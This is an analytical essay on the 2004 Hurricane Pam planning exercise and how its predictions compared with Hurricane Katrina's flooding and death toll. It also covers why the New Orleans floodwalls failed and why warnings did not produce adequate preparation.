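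The death toll depended heavily on how many people left. IEM started with research on how Louisianans behave in hurricanes, including evacuation rates for Hurricane Georges. It then asked each parish's emergency director whether the figure for that parish was credible under current plans. The combined estimate was that 36% would evacuate, leaving about 1.2 million people in the area. About 5% of them die in the scenario, which is at the low end of the 5 to 10% that Walter Maestri of Jefferson Parish had suggested to reporters in 2002.

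The total of 61,290 deaths looks much more exact than such an estimate can be. Some FEMA officials at the exercise thought it was too high, although the parishes had accepted it. FEMA's 2001 work plan had mentioned a possible 5,000 deaths in New Orleans, while the 2004 figure for Orleans Parish, which has the same boundaries as the city, was 24,250. Other participants questioned the depth of the water, but further analysis with different models gave similar results. Official accounts also differ on the total. The Senate chapter gives 67,000, and FEMA rounded it to 60,000 in its briefing slides during Katrina.

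### What the draft plan contained

IEM combined the groups' notes into a 120-page draft, the *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan*, dated 6 August 2004. According to a note at the front, the draft is unedited and is not official policy.

According to the chapter on supplies, survivors would need 1.53 million gallons of water (306 truckloads) and 5.5 million pounds of ice (138 truckloads) a day. Seventy-two hours before landfall, the state would ask FEMA to start moving about a day's supply to Camp Beauregard, a military base outside the flood area.

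Under the rescue plan, boats and helicopters would take people to the nearest high ground and then to one of four bases at the water's edge, where medical workers would pick out the most urgent cases. They would then go to one of three Temporary Medical Operations Staging Areas (TMOSAs) at universities in Baton Rouge, Thibodaux and Hammond. Staff there would clean, register and examine them before sending them to a hospital or shelter. The planners expected 7,500 patients a day. Thirty-one federal medical teams could treat 7,750, but nine of them were still in development.

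Staffing the shelters was a bigger problem. Housing 500,000 people would require 40,000 workers, and the planners hoped to recruit half of them from the evacuees. They could identify only 7,500 of the other 20,000.

The weakest part of the plan was transport on land. About 500,000 people would have to be moved from the edge of the water to the TMOSAs, at up to 100,000 a day. That would take 400 buses making five trips each, and the planners warned that there would not be enough vehicles for the first 48 to 72 hours. People would have to wait at the bases, where deliveries of water and possibly food would be critical to limiting deaths. But the chapter does not say who would provide the buses, and its sections on tasks, personnel and communications contain only "TBD" (to be determined).

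Evacuation before the storm appears mainly as background. The shelter chapter assumes that school and city buses will carry people without a vehicle. The medical chapter covers the evacuation of flooded hospitals in one sentence, which calls for the search and rescue teams to coordinate it within seven days.

To drain the city, the planners relied on a Corps plan from August 2000 for opening the levees and closing them again. Lowering the water to two feet above sea level would take about a week from the start of work, but the planners called this timetable "highly speculative". The Corps had no standby contracts for most of the work and no stock of the steel sheets it would need to close the gaps.

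### A year of follow-up

The participants knew in July 2004 that the draft was incomplete. Louisiana proposed a second large exercise on the missing topics, including transport, communications and security, but the funding never came. A smaller session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Fontenot explained that FEMA had paid for the project with end-of-year funds, which budget rules barred it from spending on federal employees' travel. FEMA officials often blamed DHS for taking part of their budget. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying such small sums itself, given how much the state had at stake.

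Eric Tolbert, then FEMA's director of response, thought the turning point came after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. He said FEMA's director returned from Asia "obsessed with catastrophic events". Tolbert told the director that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people than the tsunami, and the director said he supported paying for more planning.

The Senate chapter lists only two follow-up workshops, both in the summer of 2005. But Fontenot, Beriwal and Fairley all mention an earlier one in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006). Beriwal dates it to 29 November–3 December 2004, when about 100 officials met in New Orleans to continue the work on shelter, housing and medical care. IEM published a consolidated draft in January 2005.

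Fontenot had meanwhile started to rewrite the state's emergency plan so that each federal agency would have a counterpart in Louisiana. The revision moved responsibility for transport from the National Guard to the state transportation department. He also wanted to bring the agencies together to look for gaps in their plans, but he left for a job at IEM at the end of May 2005, before he could.

The planners finally took up transport on 25 July 2005, at a five-day workshop in New Orleans. They had planned to focus on moving supplies, but the discussion turned to buses for people whom rescuers would bring to dry land. According to the notes, planning for supplies was complete, but transport planning was "less than 10% done" once buses and people were included. Joseph Matthews, who ran the city's emergency office, said New Orleans could not carry out a large evacuation after landfall. The city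 had reserved transit and school buses but had too few qualified drivers, and it had not finished negotiating with other transport companies.

The workshop produced a timeline under which agencies would have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall. The 2004 draft implied a load of 50 people per bus, so the buses could carry 30,000 people at a time. Jules Hurst, a FEMA transport supervisor, had told the workshop that 5,000 buses a day would be needed.

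The timeline labeled the 600 buses only "Local/State/Federal" and did not divide them among the agencies. When Collins asked at the hearing who should have provided them, Fairley, Fontenot and Beriwal said the usual order applied, with local government responsible first. Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, had warned at the workshop that New Orleans lacked the resources to move its residents. He wanted a federal disaster declaration before landfall to release outside help. Fontenot told the senators that without a declaration the federal government could not hand over buses 50 hours ahead, even if it had some nearby. The timeline therefore relied partly on buses that might not be available in time.

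The last workshop, on medical care, took place on 23 and 24 August 2005. On 27 August, two days before Katrina's landfall, IEM hurriedly sent FEMA a draft of the transport plan. By then FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the project. Nobody had held a training session or an exercise to test the draft plans. The planners had also intended to combine them into a single plan and check whether the agencies had the resources to carry it out, but they never started that phase.

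### What officials used during Katrina

In a slide for a headquarters briefing at 9 a.m. on 27 August, before the storm arrived, FEMA staff compared the forecast with Hurricane Pam and warned that Katrina's effects would be worse. That day Patrick Rhode, the agency's acting deputy director, asked for a copy of the plan and learned that staff were already making many copies. Brown later said that "the Hurricane Pam book was flying everywhere". William Lokey, who led FEMA's operations in Louisiana, placed IEM employees in the federal and state operations centres to remind officials what they had agreed.

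In the early hours of 28 August, the night manager of FEMA's national coordination centre went through the plan with colleagues. She told her director that federal agencies had not yet begun a number of the tasks it assigned them.

The medical and rescue arrangements had the clearest effect. Rescuers used what participants in the July 2004 exercise had called a "lily pad" operation. They dropped people off on the nearest dry ground and went back for others, while a second group was supposed to take the survivors onward. Officials opened temporary medical operations staging areas (TMOSAs) at two of the three planned universities and a third at the New Orleans airport. Beriwal reported that almost 100,000 people passed through two of the sites. The Louisiana National Guard also used lessons from Pam when distributing food and water.

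Rescuers using the lily-pad method left people on highways and other dry spots, but often there were no vehicles to take them further. Some waited for days without food or water. The draft plan had warned of this delay a year earlier, yet no level of government had arranged the buses that the July timeline required. Fairley told the senators that officials had followed the timeline, but that "it was not successful."

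The medical workshops helped refine the temporary medical operations staging areas (TMOSAs) but did not settle how to get patients out of flooded hospitals. At 5:30 a.m. on 29 August, less than an hour before landfall, FEMA's emergency medical desk acknowledged in an email that planners had never completed the arrangements for patients left in hospitals after the storm.

### Did the exercise save lives?

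Beriwal told the Senate that Hurricane Pam "helped save lives and reduce suffering", even though the planning was incomplete. She cited a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75% of the plan to some degree. She also pointed out that 80 to 90% of residents had left before Katrina, compared with 36% in the scenario, and argued that the scenario's death toll had influenced officials. St. Amant also thought the exercise had helped. He said one result was an evacuation guide that Plaquemines Parish had delivered to every home about a month before the storm.

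Beriwal's company had run the exercise, so she had an interest in its reputation. The evacuation rate is her weakest evidence. The organisers had largely left evacuation out of the exercise, and she credited mostly the forecasts and the news coverage. The 36% was also an assumption in a worst-case scenario, so exceeding it does not show that Pam changed anyone's behaviour. Her case is much stronger for the TMOSAs, because the participants designed them in the workshops and officials then set them up. Tolbert, who had left FEMA by the time investigators interviewed him, agreed that the response would have gone worse without the exercise.

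The Senate committee accepted that Pam had improved the response, but concluded that officials had failed to apply "far too many" of its lessons. It thought the response could have been far better if the planning had finished earlier. At the hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman asked Fairley, Fontenot and St. Amant whether they had left the exercise believing that their own level of government was unprepared for a storm like Pam. St. Amant said yes for all three levels, and Fontenot agreed.

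## How closely did the flood match the predictions?

Most of what journalists and planners had described came true when Hurricane Katrina struck. Water from Lake Pontchartrain filled the city, people waited on roofs for rescue, and hospitals stopped working. But journalists and planners had also predicted tens of thousands of deaths and water coming over the top of the levees. About 1,400 people died, and most of the water in central New Orleans came through broken floodwalls.

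The table compares the outcome with a 2001 *Scientific American* article, the 2002 newspaper series by McQuaid and Schleifstein, and the scenario for the 2004 Hurricane Pam exercise. Several figures come from a comparison of Pam and Katrina that Madhu Beriwal of IEM gave to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The account of how the water got in comes from *Investigation of the Performance of the New Orleans Flood Protection Systems* (2006) by Seed, Bea and colleagues, a Berkeley-led team of 35 engineers and researchers.

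| | Scientific American, 2001 | McQuaid and Schleifstein, 2002 | Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Katrina, 2005 | Source for Katrina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Large and slow, no category given | Category 4 or 5 | Slow Category 3 | Wide Category 3, faster than Pam | Knabb and colleagues |
| Area flooded | The city, under 20 feet | The city and part of Jefferson Parish, under as much as 30 feet | The whole city, under 10 to 20 feet | About 80% of the city, under as much as 20 feet | Knabb and colleagues |
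| How the water got in | Surge crosses the delta and pours in | Over the lakefront levees | Over the levees | Mostly through breaches | Seed and colleagues |
| People who left | Extensive evacuation impossible | All but 200,000 or more, out of over 1 million | 36% | 80 to 90% | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| People stranded | 1 million in the city, 1 million nearby | Tens of thousands in one article, hundreds of thousands in another | 200,000 to 300,000 | 65,000 to over 100,000 rescued | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
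| Hospitals | No estimate | No estimate | 15% affected across 13 parishes, generators failing | All medical facilities in New Orleans affected | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Deaths | Over 100,000 | 25,000 to 100,000 | 61,290 | 1,392 | Knabb and colleagues |
| Time to drain | No estimate | 6 months or more | About a week to reach 2 feet above sea level | 43 days | Knabb and colleagues |

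### Close matches and smaller misses

The Pam scenario was most accurate about displacement and lost services. IEM expected 786,359 people in Louisiana to lose electricity, and 881,400 did. It expected 55,000 people to be in public shelters before landfall, and about 60,000 were. It expected the storm to displace 252,327 schoolchildren, and Katrina displaced more than 247,000.

Some of the matches are weaker evidence than they look. IEM had estimated that evacuees would need 200,000 trailers, and officials ordered 200,000 after Katrina, but they may have taken the number from the Pam documents. Beriwal compared Pam's estimate of 1.1 million people displaced in the long term with a figure of 1 million for Katrina, but the Katrina figure covers the whole Gulf Coast, while Pam's covers only Louisiana.

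The scenario was too mild in other respects. Katrina left 22 million tons of debris in Louisiana, compared with 12.5 million in the scenario. Two weeks after the storm, only three of the 29 medical facilities in Orleans and Jefferson parishes were fully working. FEMA had warned before landfall that Katrina would be worse than Pam, which was right about the debris and the hospitals but very wrong about the deaths.

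Jay Combe of the Corps had expected draining the city to take six months or more, partly because replacement parts for the pumps could be hard to find. Harold Gorman, who ran the city's water board, had told McQuaid and Schleifstein that most of the pumps could be running within a month, as they had been after Hurricane Betsy. Draining the city took 43 days, which was closer to Gorman's estimate.

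Scientific American had warned that the surge would cut the escape routes. Katrina did destroy sections of the Twin Span bridge east of the city, but most people had already left.

### Why far fewer people died

Pam's predicted death toll was 44 times the current count for all affected states. The count has changed over the years, but never by enough to make the prediction accurate. Louisiana had reported about 1,100 deaths by January 2006, with more than 3,000 people still missing. By that summer, the official death tolls were 1,293 for New Orleans and southern Louisiana and 306 for Mississippi, according to *Findings and Recommendations* (2006), a chapter of the Berkeley-led Independent Levee Investigation Team's study.

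Beriwal told the senators that the effect of the high evacuation rate was "quite clear". A rough calculation shows how much it can explain. The table keeps the scenario's 1.9 million people and its death rate of about 5% among those who stay, and changes only the evacuation rate:

| Share who leave | People who stay | Deaths at Pam's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.22 million | 61,290 |
| 80% | 380,000 | About 19,200 |
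| 90% | 190,000 | About 9,600 |

The evacuation therefore accounts for 42,000 to 52,000 of the roughly 60,000 predicted deaths that did not happen. But even if IEM had used the right evacuation rate, its prediction would have been 7 to 14 times too high. The estimated death rate among people who stayed is 0.4 to 0.7%, which is slightly too high because the count includes deaths in other states.

In the newspaper series, by contrast, almost all of the error was in the death rate. Its estimate that 200,000 people would stay behind in a region of just over a million implies that about 80% would leave, which is close to what happened. But its estimate of 25,000 to 100,000 deaths implies that 12.5 to 50% of those who stayed would die.

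Several factors probably helped those who stayed do better than expected. Katrina moved faster than Pam. Beriwal noted that a slow storm builds a higher surge and that drowning has historically caused nine in ten storm deaths. Helicopter and boat crews rescued at least 65,000 people. The main basin, which includes downtown, filled over about three days, so many residents there had time to climb to an upper floor or an attic. Residents of the Lower Ninth Ward, beside the Industrial Canal, had much less time. None of the investigators measured how much each factor contributed.

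FEMA's 2001 work plan came much closer, with a possible 5,000 deaths in New Orleans compared with Pam's 24,250. The 2001 planners were also more optimistic about evacuation. According to *Hurricane Pam*, the Senate's account of the exercise, their proposal had over 1 million people leaving and 300,000 to 500,000 trapped, so roughly 67 to 77% would get out. If the 5,000 deaths were all among those trapped, 1 to 1.7% of them would die. After three years of more detailed planning, the official estimates of both evacuation and deaths were further from what happened.

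Overestimating deaths is a smaller mistake for an emergency planner than underestimating them, since the planner has to find enough boats and doctors. The overestimate matters more to someone judging how well experts can forecast a catastrophe. The experts described the kind of disaster correctly but overestimated its death toll by a factor of 18 to 72 or more.

### How the floodwalls failed

The few floodwalls that broke before the water reached their tops let in most of the water that flooded the centre of the city.

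The walls along the drainage canals were I-walls, which are thin concrete walls on top of earth levees, with steel sheets reaching down into the soil. When the canal rises, the water pushes the wall towards the houses. If the wall leans, a gap can open between it and the soil on the canal side. Water fills the gap and presses on the buried steel as well as the exposed concrete. The force of still water on a wall grows with the square of its depth, so a gap that triples the depth of water against the wall multiplies the force by nine. The gap also splits the levee in two, leaving only the soil on the land side to hold the wall in place.

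Weak soil can then slide, carrying the wall with it. Or water can seep under the steel sheets and wash away the ground behind the wall until it collapses. EMC Consultants' *Peer Review Report London Avenue Canal I-wall Load Test* (2007), a review for the Corps, describes the gap as a possible path for this seepage.

After the storm, the Corps set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET) to find out what had gone wrong. According to PI Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, the task force found that foundations had failed at four places before the water reached the design level: one on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal and one on the Industrial Canal. All four were I-walls, and a gap had opened on the canal side of each.

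Seed and colleagues agreed that the water in the two drainage canals stayed well below both the design level and the tops of the walls. They concluded that the soil had slid at two of the three breaches and that seepage had undermined the third. They also found sections that seemed close to failing before the breaches elsewhere lowered the water and relieved the pressure.

Ivor van Heerden of the LSU Hurricane Center led Louisiana's official investigation, Team Louisiana. As early as November 2005, he blamed the canal failures on a design that did not allow for the very weak soil, according to Government Executive's *New Orleans levee design faulted in report* (2005). The team's final report largely repeated others' technical findings and focused on the decisions behind the failures, according to Associated Press' *Study Reports Corps Caused Katrina Disaster*. The report found that the Corps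 had ignored hurricane research and built levees and floodwalls lower than Congress had ordered.

Team Louisiana therefore adds little independent evidence about the soil, but the agreement between the other two teams is convincing. The Corps was investigating its own work and had a strong reason to blame Katrina's size. Instead it described the defences as "a system in name only", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*.

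The investigators disagreed more about the Industrial Canal. IPET found that one wall there failed while the water was still below the design level. Seed and colleagues attributed both large breaches beside the Lower Ninth Ward mainly to seepage, although water had also come over the top. Hassan Mashriqui, an LSU researcher on the state's team, emphasised the height of the water. Fischetti's *Protecting New Orleans* (2006), a follow-up article in Scientific American, reports Mashriqui's calculation that the funnel between the two shipping channels raised the surge by 20 to 40%. Higher water and poor foundations could both have contributed to the breaches.

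Seed and colleagues had written that the Corps wanted gates on all three drainage canals and that quarrels between local boards prevented this. Two members of the team retracted the claim about ten years later, according to *Major levee failure investigations after Hurricane Katrina*, a page by Levees.org, a New Orleans group that campaigns to hold the Corps accountable. The Corps had recommended gates for only two of the canals and higher walls for the 17th Street Canal, as Schleifstein (2018) reported in *Study Corps decisions not Orleans Levee Board doomed canal walls in Katrina*.

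### How much difference the breaches made

Seed and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the water in the main basin came through the three breaches on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals. The Corps' figure is 65%, but it covers the whole New Orleans area and four I-wall breaches.

The Orleans Avenue Canal, between the other two, shows what might have happened without a breach. Its walls held, but builders had left a gap about 300 feet long near the southern end, where the defences were some six feet lower. Water poured through the gap and flooded the surrounding streets until the surge went down. But at the three breaches, the water had scoured the ground to well below sea level, so the lake kept draining into the city until the floodwater reached the level of the lake on Thursday 1 September, three days after landfall.

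East of the city the surge was higher than the levees, so some flooding was unavoidable. But builders had made long stretches of levee facing Lake Borgne out of sand and shell dredged from the nearby shipping channels. The surge washed these stretches away while it was still rising, then crossed the swamp behind them and easily overtopped a second, lower levee. In St. Bernard Parish the water reached about 12 feet above sea level. Seed and colleagues thought that levees of compacted clay would have let some water over the top without collapsing, and that the swamp could have absorbed most of that water.

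Before the storm, residents had read the Corps' estimate that the lakefront levees had a less than 1 in 300 chance of being overtopped in any year. That estimate assumed that the defences would stay standing. The real chance of a flood also included the chance of a wall failing at a lower water level, which nobody had published. The drainage canal walls should have withstood Katrina's surge in the canals.

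### Who had warned of breaches?

Some people had mentioned that a levee might break. McQuaid and Schleifstein listed a breach, overtopping and heavy rain as ways for water to get inside the levees, though Joseph Suhayda, their main source on the flood, did not expect a levee to break. The Times-Picayune claimed in the introduction to a graphic on its website that storms weaker than Category 3 "could break through the levees", but this was probably a loose description of overtopping, since the series was mostly about the height of the levees.

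Others had identified where the defences would fail but not how. Engineers had recommended gates to keep surges out of the city's canals since at least 1968, according to Fischetti's 2006 article. Mashriqui said the Pam scenario had included the funnel effect near the Industrial Canal. These warnings were useful because gates at the lake would have kept the surge away from the weak walls, even if the people who proposed them were thinking only about high water.

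None of the main public predictions described a floodwall failing because of weak soil while the water was still below its top. An engineer would need the design calculations and soil samples to predict that, which a journalist reading surge maps didn't have. Seed and colleagues thought independent experts reviewing the designs would probably have caught many of the errors.

### What an undated warning commits its author to

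Fischetti wrote in Scientific American in 2001 that "a direct hit is inevitable," but he gave no date. A hurricane in 2050 would have fitted his warning just as well as Katrina did. The warning looked very accurate because Katrina arrived less than four years later.

Suppose a flood has the same chance p of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of at least one flood in n years is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 3% over three years and 26% over thirty. Even if someone published a correct warning of this risk, there would be about a 74% chance of no flood in the next thirty years.

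Such a warning is therefore hard to disprove. New Orleans would have to go 298 years without flooding before the chance of so long a gap fell below 5%. Calling a flood "inevitable" is even harder to disprove, because with any constant yearly chance above zero, the chance of at least one flood eventually gets close to 100%.

Katrina's arrival soon after the warning is some reason to prefer the higher estimate of the risk, but one event is not enough to confirm it. The probability of a flood within three years is about 1% if the yearly chance is 1 in 300, and about 3% if it is 1 in 100. These figures leave out the increase in risk as the land sank.

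The warnings predicted that if a storm came, the levees would be too low for certain surges, the water would stay inside them, and people without cars would be trapped. Katrina was a good test of these predictions, and most of them held up. The date it struck is little evidence of whether the experts had the yearly risk right.

### Hindsight and selective memory

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning its outcome. The articles and planning documents from before 2005 offer some protection against it because their text is fixed. But people can still remember them selectively and interpret them based on what happened later.

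A column in the Sun Journal (2005) said there had "never been a more prophetic series in American journalism" than "Washing Away". It quoted the lines about people drowning in their homes and survivors waiting on roofs, which closely match what happened in Katrina. A few paragraphs earlier in the series, McQuaid and Schleifstein had described winds of at least 155 miles an hour blowing many houses apart. Most of the city felt far weaker winds in Katrina.

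The series gave so many numbers that its admirers and critics can each accurately quote one that supports their view. The introduction to "The Big One", the part of the series about the flood, warned that even a moderate storm "could kill thousands", which is the closest the series came to the real death toll. The same article also predicted 25,000 to 100,000 deaths.

The breaches may have changed how people remembered the warnings. *The Big One*, in New Orleans Magazine, recalls years of predictions that a Category 5 hurricane would be deadly "as levees broke". The House of Representatives' inquiry went further, stating that some levees breached "as many had predicted they would", and the Independent Levee Investigation Team (2006) quoted that passage at the head of a chapter. Many people had predicted that water would get past the levees, but far fewer had predicted that the levees would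 break. The writers may have been using "breach" loosely, as many people do, and the word later became the subject of a political dispute. But their wording credits forecasters with predicting something that most of them had considered unlikely.

The result of any item-by-item comparison also depends on which items are chosen after the event. Adding power cuts and school closures makes the Pam scenario look more accurate, and adding wind damage makes the newspaper series look less accurate. Beriwal's comparison for the Senate included several misses, such as the death toll and the hospitals, but her company had written the scenario and she chose which items to list.

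Selection also happens among predicted disasters. When Katrina struck, the next two disasters on the Red Cross's 2002 list, earthquakes in Missouri and San Francisco, had not happened. If Hurricane Georges had held the course it was on 16 hours before landfall in 1998, New Orleans might have flooded before any of these articles appeared. If Katrina had turned away as Georges did, the articles would have contained the same evidence about the levees, but hardly anyone would have called them prophetic.

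## Why did the warnings not lead to adequate preparation?

Researchers have blamed the failure to prepare for Katrina on how people think about rare dangers, how government agencies work, and the rewards politicians get for spending money. *Preventable Catastrophe* (Parker, Stern, Paglia and colleagues, 2009) uses all three explanations. They overlap. For example, a budget request could be refused because officials misjudged a risk, because agencies were fighting each other, or because voters weren't interested.

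### What the people in charge knew

The White House had been warned of a flood, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lack of preparation. A hurricane hitting New Orleans was one of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the federal government used to set its disaster preparedness goals, and a White House aide had chaired the group that wrote them. In February 2005, two White House officials received an email comparing the possible devastation in New Orleans with that of the recent Indian Ocean tsunami. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, recalled telling President George W. Bush after the tsunami that the agency could not handle a catastrophe of that size.

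These details come from *Additional Views*, a statement by six Democratic senators, including Lieberman and Levin, printed with the main Senate report. The senators were criticising a Republican president, and Brown, who lost his job over Katrina, had a reputation to defend. But the email and the planning scenarios don't depend on Brown's memory.

The business professors Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call this kind of failure a "predictable surprise", in which leaders have all the information they need to see a crisis coming but take no effective action to prevent it. Leaders know that the problem will not solve itself, and people in the organisation can see it getting worse. Fixing it is expensive and brings no immediate benefit. People also tend to keep arrangements that seem to work, and small groups may block change to protect their own interests.

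Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, applies this definition to the Corps and FEMA. Much of it fits, since the levees were sinking, the marshes were disappearing, and the plan to restore the coast would have cost $14 billion. It fits the broken floodwalls less clearly. Irons argues that the Corps had known about the danger of breaches since the early 1980s, and mentions a dispute with a contractor over the soil. But even if the Corps knew, other officials had much less reason to expect walls to fail before the water reached the top.

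The definition also fits many problems that have not yet caused a disaster, so it cannot by itself explain why officials neglected this one. Irons looks for the cause within the agencies. When agencies split expertise and responsibility among separate units, employees who notice a problem can easily leave it to someone else.

### FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

FEMA had failed before, and after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 outside reviewers called it "a patient in triage" and criticised its leadership. The agency improved under James Lee Witt, who had run Arkansas's emergency office, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate report. Joe Allbaugh, who replaced Witt in 2001, told Congress that many people worried federal disaster aid had become "an oversized entitlement program". He wanted state and local governments to do more.

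Before FEMA joined DHS in 2003, it helped states prepare for disasters as well as respond to them, and its grants gave it a say in their plans and exercises. In January 2004 Tom Ridge, the first DHS secretary, moved many of those grants to an office that specialised in terrorism. Brown had warned Ridge that separating preparation from response would make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated". Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, decided in July 2005 to remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work, but the change took effect in October, too late to affect the response to Katrina.

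Brown also accused DHS of taking $77.9 million from FEMA over three budget years, which he said had reduced the agency's discretionary budget by 14.8%. Andrew Maner, the department's chief financial officer, conceded only that DHS had taken $25 million from FEMA's base budget. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the House of Representatives' inquiry, Maner explained that one disputed transfer of $30.6 million was money left over from the 2002 Winter Olympics. Congress had allowed DHS to spend such leftover money on its own start-up costs.

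The requests that DHS refused are stronger evidence than the disputed transfers. FEMA asked for $100 million for catastrophe planning in the 2004 budget year. The next year it asked for $80 million to improve its national response teams and $20 million to plan for housing after a catastrophe. DHS turned down all three requests. These refusals directly affected the kind of work that hurricane planners in Louisiana were struggling to finish, though FEMA might have planned badly even with full funding.

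FEMA's emergency response teams, which set up a joint command with state officials after a disaster, had shrunk from between 125 and 175 members to about 25. On 30 June 2004, just over two weeks before the Hurricane Pam exercise, the agency's senior field coordinators told Brown in a memo that the teams were "unprepared" and had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". Brown did not reply, and later said he could not get the money. The team FEMA sent to New Orleans a year later was new and had never trained together.

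### Did terrorism crowd out hurricanes?

Terry Ebbert, New Orleans's director of homeland security, asked to use a federal grant to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed aluminium boats so that the fire and police departments could rescue people from a flood. Federal officials refused the request. In Alabama, state officials complained that almost all of their roughly 50 exercises a year had to involve terrorism, even though they thought a natural disaster was much more likely.

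Suzanne Mencer, who had run the federal grants office, replied that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it was also useful after an attack. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, gave this view some support in July 2005, when they found that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities DHS wanted emergency workers to have would be useful in both kinds of disaster. Both accounts are plausible, because a radio or an evacuation exercise could easily serve both purposes, but a rescue boat was harder to justify as protection against terrorism.

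The Senate committee found no evidence that moving FEMA into DHS was itself a problem. It blamed weak leadership, a lack of resources and the decision to separate preparation from response. In additional views printed with *Hurricane Katrina*, critics of this conclusion argued that FEMA needed to be independent, with its own budget and a direct line to the president. James Carafano and Richard Weitz, in an analysis for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought many of the complaints about DHS were unfounded.

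*Using Organizations*, an article on FEMA in *Homeland Security Affairs*, notes that other relief organisations also failed, including some that had never been part of DHS, which makes it harder to blame the shift in focus to terrorism. The reorganisation probably helps explain why FEMA was weaker in 2005 than in the late 1990s, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the city and state had not arranged enough buses and drivers.

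New Orleans's emergency plan included a promise to help people who could not evacuate on their own, but no arrangements for doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*, an account of the Senate committee's findings. The head of Louisiana's transportation department had personally accepted the job of arranging transport, but the department had done nothing to prepare. Because responsibility was divided, each government could leave the problem to another, and residents could not easily find out that nobody was solving it.

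### What voters reward

Politicians may also have had little to gain from preparing. According to Birkland and Waterman's study of federalism's role in Katrina, citizens take little notice when local governments ignore rules on natural hazards, while presidents and members of Congress enjoy taking credit for disaster aid.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward spending on disaster relief and disaster preparedness differently. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on disaster damage and federal spending in each US county. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood control, training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a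 year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars.

For each election, Healy and Malhotra added up the spending in each county over the previous three years. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with spending, after allowing for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and the national result that year. They measured spending as ln(dollars per person + 1) because a few counties received very large sums and many received nothing.

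Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained an estimated 0.77 percentage points there, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, rules out an effect as large as the one estimated for relief.

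Healy and Malhotra also tested several possible reasons. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply responding to the latest payment. Larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, and grants for shared needs such as debris removal had no measurable effect. This may help explain the result for preparedness, since almost all preparedness money pays for things people share, such as levees.

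There is some evidence that the government can make preparedness more popular. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on reducing disaster risks. The change in the Democratic vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the party in counties with the project than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the selected communities may have differed from the others in ways they could not measure. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001.

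The study fits the general neglect of preparation, but it is less direct evidence about New Orleans because it covers votes for president, and Congress decided the levee budget. Healy and Malhotra looked briefly at Senate elections and again found an effect close to zero, though the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Voters usually reward relief spending, but this doesn't seem to have helped the president's party after Katrina. The federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in aid, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may have remembered the slow rescue more than the aid that followed.

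### How reliable is the $15 estimate?

Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They first compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% rise in spending, which cost $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage. Average damage was $47 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent, in a single four-year cycle.

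They then added up the benefits over later cycles, assuming an interest rate of 4% a year (17% per cycle) and a depreciation rate of 6% a year (26% per cycle) for preparedness projects. The total is 7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or a little over $15.

The $15 figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of about $3 to $27 from the standard error on the first step alone. If projects lose 10% of their value a year instead of 6%, the estimate falls to about $10. Healy and Malhotra also warn that $15 is an average. If the government funds its most useful projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the previous ones did.

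Another weakness of the method is that counties did not receive preparedness money at random, so something else may have reduced damage in the places that received it. Treating the result as a simple percentage effect also overstates the benefit in places that spent little, because at $1 per person, raising spending by 1% raises the spending measure by only about 0.5%. The result could also understate the benefit, because the damage figures cover property and crops but not deaths, and preventing deaths was a main reason to prepare in New Orleans.

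Even $3 would be a good return, but the estimate averages many kinds of projects across the country, including beach protection and fire training. It cannot show what another dollar for the New Orleans levees would have achieved, especially if the Corps had spent it on more floodwalls with the same design errors.

### Near misses and short memories

Psychological explanations start from people's difficulty in preparing for something they have never experienced. Meyer, in *Why We Under-Prepare for Hazards*, described Hurricane Ivan in 2004 as a "full dress rehearsal" for Katrina that exposed many of the same weaknesses. The Pam exercise took place 13 months before Katrina and left levee breaches out of its scenario, although Meyer wrote that it took place just weeks before and included them. Officials therefore had more time than Meyer's account implies, but a less complete warning.

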